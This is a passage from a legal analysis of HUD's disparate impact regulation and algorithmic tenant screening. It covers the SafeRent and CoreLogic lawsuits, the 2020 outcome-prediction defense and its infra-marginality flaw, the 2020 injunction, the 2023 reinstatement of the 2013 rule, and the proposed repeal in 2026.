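SafeRent argued that the act did not apply to it because landlords make the housing decisions. Judge Angel Kelley (2023) disagreed in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, relying on the act's concern with results and on the plaintiffs' account of how the score worked. The plaintiffs said that landlords chose the minimum score but could not change the algorithm and did not know how SafeRent calculated the score. Kelley reasoned that, if this was true, SafeRent "effectively controls the decision". Kelley also let the federal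 claims against Metropolitan go ahead.

Metropolitan's reply to Louis would have helped it under HUD's proposal. A landlord that can't override the screening can easily show that it did not determine the model's methods. Metropolitan would still have had to prove that SafeRent set industry standards, but if it succeeded, Louis would have had no disparate impact claim against it under the Fair Housing Act, however large the disparity.

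The case against SafeRent ended in a $2.275 million settlement, which the court approved on November 20, 2024, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a case page by the plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein. Fortune (2024) reported that SafeRent agreed to leave its score out of some reports, including those on applicants with vouchers. Landlords who ask for a score must certify that the applicant does not have a voucher. These terms last five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024).

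One suit changed a product that many landlords use, which is the kind of result HUD had in mind. But Kelley ruled only that the allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue. No court decided whether the score was discriminatory, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

### Suing the vendor: CoreLogic

The Connecticut case went to trial, and CoreLogic won. Carmen Arroyo wanted to move to a larger apartment in her building with her son Mikhail, who had a serious brain injury. The property manager, WinnResidential, ran his details through CoreLogic's CrimSAFE, which searches for criminal records, and rejected him. CrimSAFE had found a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which was later withdrawn. Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center argued that such screening disproportionately excluded Hispanic and Black applicants.

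In July 2023, six days before Kelley's ruling, the trial judge held in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023) that the Fair Housing Act did not cover CoreLogic, because the landlord made the decision. The federal government, with HUD lawyers on its brief, asked the appeals court to send the case back. It argued that a screening company can violate the act without making the rental decision, as Law360 (2023) reported.

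In February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit accepted part of this argument. It held in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* that the act does not exclude any class of defendant, so a company can be liable even if it isn't a landlord. Arroyo still lost, because she had not proved that CoreLogic was the direct cause of the rejection.

The court emphasized how much WinnResidential controlled. The landlord chose which offenses counted and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. It also decided who could see the full report, and it could accept an applicant despite a record. The court required the harm to follow at the "first step" after the defendant's conduct, but the landlord's decisions came in between. It was not enough that CoreLogic could foresee the rejection or had made housing harder to get.

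Arroyo also argued that the landlord, WinnResidential, had merely passed on CoreLogic's judgment. The court replied that the screening policies were WinnResidential's own and that it had not acted as a "mere conduit". But when WinnResidential earlier answered Arroyo's complaint to a state commission, it said it did not know the facts behind its criminal background findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports.

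The court also held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no standing to sue, because an organization cannot create its own injury by spending money to oppose a company's practices. The ruling makes suits against vendors harder to bring, since an advocacy group can investigate a product that many landlords use, but a rejected applicant may never learn which company's software was involved. An organization may still be able to sue if it can show damage to its housing services.

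As of June 2026, Law360's page tracking *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. Corelogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* listed no development after the February decision. That decision binds federal trial courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont, but not the Massachusetts court that ruled against SafeRent.

The two cases fit HUD's theory better than their opposite results suggest. WinnResidential configured CrimSAFE itself, so it probably could not have used the defense, which requires that the defendant not determine the model's inputs and methods. It would have remained liable for any unjustified disparity, although the vendor was not liable. With SafeRent's fixed score, the landlord might have escaped liability, but under Kelley's ruling the tenant still had a claim against the vendor.

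Products in between are harder to deal with. Suppose a vendor sells a secret, fixed score and tells landlords to make their own decisions. A landlord picks a cut-off within the recommended range and almost always follows it. In the Second Circuit, the vendor would argue that the landlord's choices came between its score and the rejection. Under HUD's proposal, the landlord would argue that he had used a standard model as intended. The tenant could answer the vendor by proving that the landlord was a mere conduit, but that would also help the landlord show that the model wasn't his. If she failed to prove it, she could lose to both.

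## What happened to the rule from 2019 to 2026

In September 2020, HUD replaced its three proposed defenses for algorithms with a different one, but a federal judge blocked it the day before it would have taken effect. The 2013 rule therefore stayed in force throughout, and in January 2026 HUD proposed to repeal it.

### The public comments

HUD received 45,758 comments on the 2019 proposal, up from 1,923 the year before, when it first asked the public whether to change the 2013 rule. After a change of administration, HUD (2021) acknowledged that most of the comments on the proposal opposed it.

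Insurers, mortgage lenders, banking associations and real estate agents were among those who commented. Some supporters wrote that small banks could not afford to defend these lawsuits. One wrote that a growing number of banks were leaving the mortgage business, but also found the costs and benefits hard to quantify. Other supporters wrote that the 2013 rule forced landlords and lenders to consider race in order to avoid disparate impact claims. This was probably their best argument, because Kennedy had a similar worry about quotas in *Inclusive Communities*. But it is an argument for limiting disparate impact claims in general, and it doesn't explain why landlords should get an extra defense for using an algorithm instead of a paper checklist.

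Supporters and opponents also disagreed about whether *Inclusive Communities* had changed the law. Supporters wrote that the decision required robust causality and the 2013 rule did not. Opponents replied that in all but one appeals court decision since *Inclusive Communities*, judges had treated robust causality as the causation requirement already in the 2013 rule.

The opponents included civil rights groups, digital rights groups and academics. Some of their objections to the algorithm defenses were more practical than Selbst's. One was that the validation defense might have made it harder for small developers to compete, because large companies can more easily afford outside validation.

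Two research centers at New York University, the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law and AI Now Institute (2019), pointed out that HUD had not defined how accurate a model must be to count as "predictive". They compared models that classify chest X-rays, which can score 0.98 on a measure of accuracy, with models that predict reoffending, which score about 0.7. A landlord could have called a model with either score predictive. They also cited a lawsuit by Houston teachers over an algorithm that rated their teaching, in which the court found that the teachers could hardly understand their own ratings without discovery. HUD's proposal would have required a tenant to explain what was wrong with a secret model before discovery.

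Fourteen scholars and researchers signed this letter. Selbst did not, although its footnotes cite his Slate article and his paper with Barocas. He also did not sign a comment from a coalition of 23 advocacy groups and individual experts. The think tank New America, which joined the coalition, described its objections in *HUD's New Rule Paves the Way for Rampant Algorithmic Discrimination* (2020).

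### The 2020 rule

HUD's final rule, published on September 24, 2020, kept most of the proposal. A plaintiff still had to plead that a policy was arbitrary, artificial and unnecessary, and a defendant still only had to produce evidence that it advanced a valid interest. HUD also kept the statement that its regulations do not require or encourage anyone to collect demographic data. It removed the sentence that would have protected parties who lacked such data, because that sentence had "created uncertainty and confusion".

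HUD dropped the algorithm defenses, which it now thought "would likely have been unnecessarily broad in their effect". It expected the law on artificial intelligence to develop further and considered it "premature at this time to more directly address algorithms".

The replacement, the outcome-prediction defense, was available only after the pleading stage. The defendant had to show that:

1. The policy is intended to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will default.
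2. The prediction represents a valid interest.
3. The predicted outcome "does not or would not have a disparate impact" on protected classes compared with similarly situated people outside them.

The defense failed if the plaintiff proved that a less discriminatory alternative would produce the same outcome without materially greater costs or other material burdens for the defendant. The 2019 defenses had no such exception.

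It also no longer mattered who had built the model or whether its inputs were proxies. HUD called this a "results-based approach" and thought it consistent with many of the comments. A landlord could no longer win just by going through a list of innocent-looking inputs. Selbst's main complaint about the original defenses had been that they allowed this.

### Testing a model by its results

HUD illustrated the new defense with a lender that rejects members of a protected class more often than other people. HUD reasoned that if the lender's standard is too strict for them, those who do get loans should default less often than other borrowers. If they default at least as often, the lender could argue that its model is not too strict.

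This works well enough if the two groups have a similar mix of safe and risky applicants, but it can fail badly if they don't. The numbers in this example are invented, and each percentage is an applicant's true risk of default:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 90 at 1%, 10 at 10% | 50 at 8%, 50 at 10% |
| Approved | All 100 | Only the 50 at 8% |
| Expected default rate of borrowers | 1.9% | 8% |

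The lender is stricter with group B, since it rejected every B applicant with a 10% risk of default and approved every A applicant with the same risk. The riskiest people it accepts have a 10% risk in group A and an 8% risk in group B. By HUD's reasoning, the lender is still not too strict with group B, because B borrowers default about four times as often. But group A's average is low because most of its members are very safe, so comparing averages doesn't reveal the highest risk the lender accepts in each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

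A lender that used race to set the two cut-offs would be discriminating on purpose. But a model can produce the same result without using race if it overestimates the risk of people with a feature common in group B.

The words "similarly situated" might solve the problem if a court took them to mean people with the same risk. The court would then compare the applicants with a 10% risk in each group, see that only those in group A got loans, and reject the defense. But HUD's example compares people who received loans. The approved members of group B have an 8% risk and nobody in group A does, so there is no borrower in group A to compare them with.

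A real lender also doesn't know anyone's true risk, and it has no repayment records for the people it rejected. It would probably estimate their risk with the model the plaintiff is challenging. If the model wrongly rates the rejected B applicants at 14%, the lender can say that nobody in group A is similarly situated to them.

The exception for a less discriminatory alternative may not help much either. Suppose the plaintiff proposes that the lender approve everyone with a risk of 10% or less. Group B gets 50 more loans, none of them riskier than loans the lender already makes to group A. But the overall default rate rises from 3.9% to about 5.5%, so the lender can deny that this is the "same outcome". An 8% limit for everyone would lower the default rate to 3.5% and narrow the gap in approval rates from 50 percentage points to 40, but only by rejecting ten more people in group A. Nobody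 in group B would gain a loan.

The defense also relies on the recorded outcomes being fair. A landlord could use biased records of late payments to defend a model trained on them.

New America predicted that the defense could work as a safe harbor for landlords who hand their decisions to algorithms, since it did not require them to audit anything. It also wrote that the rule removed the disparate impact test for most cases involving algorithms, which is an overstatement because it overlooks the exception. Still, plaintiffs would first have had to meet the pleading requirements, and many would probably have lost at that stage.

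HUD came to share some of this criticism. In 2021, it wrote that the defense would in practice exempt most insurance practices and many lending practices from disparate impact liability. Even in the 2020 rule, HUD had said that a general waiver for insurers would be inappropriate. It also thought the defense seemed to call for "comparators" that its own experience had shown to be inappropriate, though it did not say which ones.

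### The injunction

The nonprofits Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and Housing Works sued HUD four days after it published the rule. Other plaintiffs brought similar cases in California and Connecticut. On October 25, 2020, Judge Mark Mastroianni (2020) postponed the entire rule and barred HUD from enforcing it, in *Memorandum and Order Regarding Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

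The plaintiffs argued that the rule violated the Fair Housing Act, that HUD had not justified it adequately, and that HUD had added the outcome-prediction defense without letting the public comment on it. Mastroianni considered only the second argument. Federal law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, and a court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

One of HUD's two main reasons for the changes was that they brought its regulation into line with *Inclusive Communities*. Mastroianni thought both sides had exaggerated on this point. The plaintiffs had claimed that no court supported the requirement to plead that a policy is arbitrary, but that language appears in *Inclusive Communities*, and they had ignored the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Ellis*. However, he knew of no judicial decision that contained the outcome-prediction defense, the reference to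 profit, or the new requirements for an alternative policy. He thought these changes risked "effectively neutering disparate impact liability" and that HUD had not justified them adequately.

Selbst was right about the outcome-prediction defense, which HUD had invented. His criticism of the requirement that an alternative policy be "equally effective" was less convincing, since that phrase comes from *Wards Cove*.

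HUD also justified the rule as a way to provide clarity, but Mastroianni found that its undefined terms and "perplexing defenses" reduced clarity. The uncertainty over "similarly situated" is an example.

He also found that the Massachusetts center would suffer irreparable harm, because it would have to spend more on preparing cases and abandon some that it could win under the 2013 rule. HUD had not identified any particular harm from waiting, and the 2013 rule was workable for both sides.

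This ruling was preliminary. HUD appealed in December 2020, but after President Biden took office the two sides agreed to end the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Massachusetts Fair Housing Center v. HUD*. The plaintiffs dropped the case in February 2024, before any final ruling. No court decided whether the outcome-prediction defense was consistent with the Fair Housing Act, and no defendant could use it under HUD's rule.

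### The return of the 2013 rule

On January 26, 2021, Biden ordered HUD to examine the effects of the 2020 rule. In June, HUD proposed to restore the 2013 rule. In 2020, it had treated *Inclusive Communities* as setting new limits on disparate impact liability, but it now believed that Kennedy had described limits that already existed. He had written that disparate impact liability "has always been properly limited", and had quoted the phrase about artificial and arbitrary barriers from a 1971 case.

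HUD also made a good point about pleading. *Inclusive Communities* reached the Supreme Court after a full trial, so the justices did not have to decide what a plaintiff must put in a complaint. Kennedy had described some earlier housing cases as the heartland of disparate impact law. HUD argued that the plaintiffs in those cases would have failed under the 2020 rule, because until after discovery they lacked specific facts showing that a policy was arbitrary.

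This proposal drew 10,113 comments. HUD announced the final version on March 17, 2023 (HUD, 2023), and it took effect on May 1, according to Ballotpedia's *Reinstatement of HUD's Discriminatory Effects Standard rule (2023)*.

The three-step test that HUD reinstated has no special provision for algorithms, so a landlord has to justify relying on a model's score the same way he would justify a rule he wrote himself.

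### The proposed repeal

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to review their regulations. In September, HUD issued a memorandum on fair housing enforcement. HUD also revoked guidance documents it considered inconsistent with the text of the Fair Housing Act, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

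On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed deleting the three-step test without replacing it. It argued that case law keeps developing, so a fixed regulation becomes outdated. It also relied on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes for themselves and may not simply defer to an agency. HUD concluded that courts should work out the details of disparate impact liability.

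*Loper Bright* makes HUD's regulation less important in court, but judges may still find an agency's interpretation persuasive. Landlords, tenants and HUD's staff also use a regulation to know what to expect. Disparate impact liability doesn't depend on deference to HUD, because in 2015 the Supreme Court found it in the Fair Housing Act without relying on the 2013 rule.

HUD also described its past rules, including the 2020 rule, as imposing "a presumption of unlawful discrimination when any variance in outcomes exists". This is wrong about the 2013 rule, under which a disparity alone is not enough to create that presumption, and it fits the 2020 rule even less well.

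HUD allowed 30 days for comments instead of its usual 60. It said that the repeal would not "affect any rights or obligations" and that it had already considered many comments on the subject, including the 45,758 from 2019. Most of those had opposed a less drastic change.

In August, HUD made a second proposal, to remove the provisions covering unintentional effects from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. The Justice Department had removed such provisions from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025.

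HUD's legal argument is stronger here because the Supreme Court said in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, whereas it held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate impact claims. HUD also argued that disparate impact rules push organizations to balance outcomes by race, which may violate the Constitution. Opponents of disparate impact could make the same argument about housing, but they would have to deal with *Inclusive Communities*, in which Justice Kennedy addressed the danger of quotas by limiting disparate impact claims.

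HUD had not finalized the January repeal when it issued this supplement. Comments on the supplement were due by October 9, 60 days after its scheduled publication on August 10.

### What repeal would leave in place

The Fair Housing Act and *Inclusive Communities* would still apply without HUD's regulation. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* points out that HUD does not claim disparate impact liability is invalid. A rejected tenant could still sue a landlord over a screening model, even if HUD did not want to pursue the case. State discrimination laws would also remain, and state attorneys general issued their own guidance in September 2026.

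Repeal would not bring back any of the algorithm defenses. A landlord could still argue that his model uses no close proxies for protected characteristics or that it predicts accurately, but a judge would decide how much that proves.

If HUD repeals the rule, the main loss would be the common test. Before 2013, courts disagreed about who had to prove what, and they could disagree again. In the Eighth Circuit, which decided *Ellis*, a tenant might have to explain in her complaint why a secret score is arbitrary. The Second Circuit used to make the defendant prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. If it did so again, a landlord in New York could find a screening model harder to defend than under the current rule.
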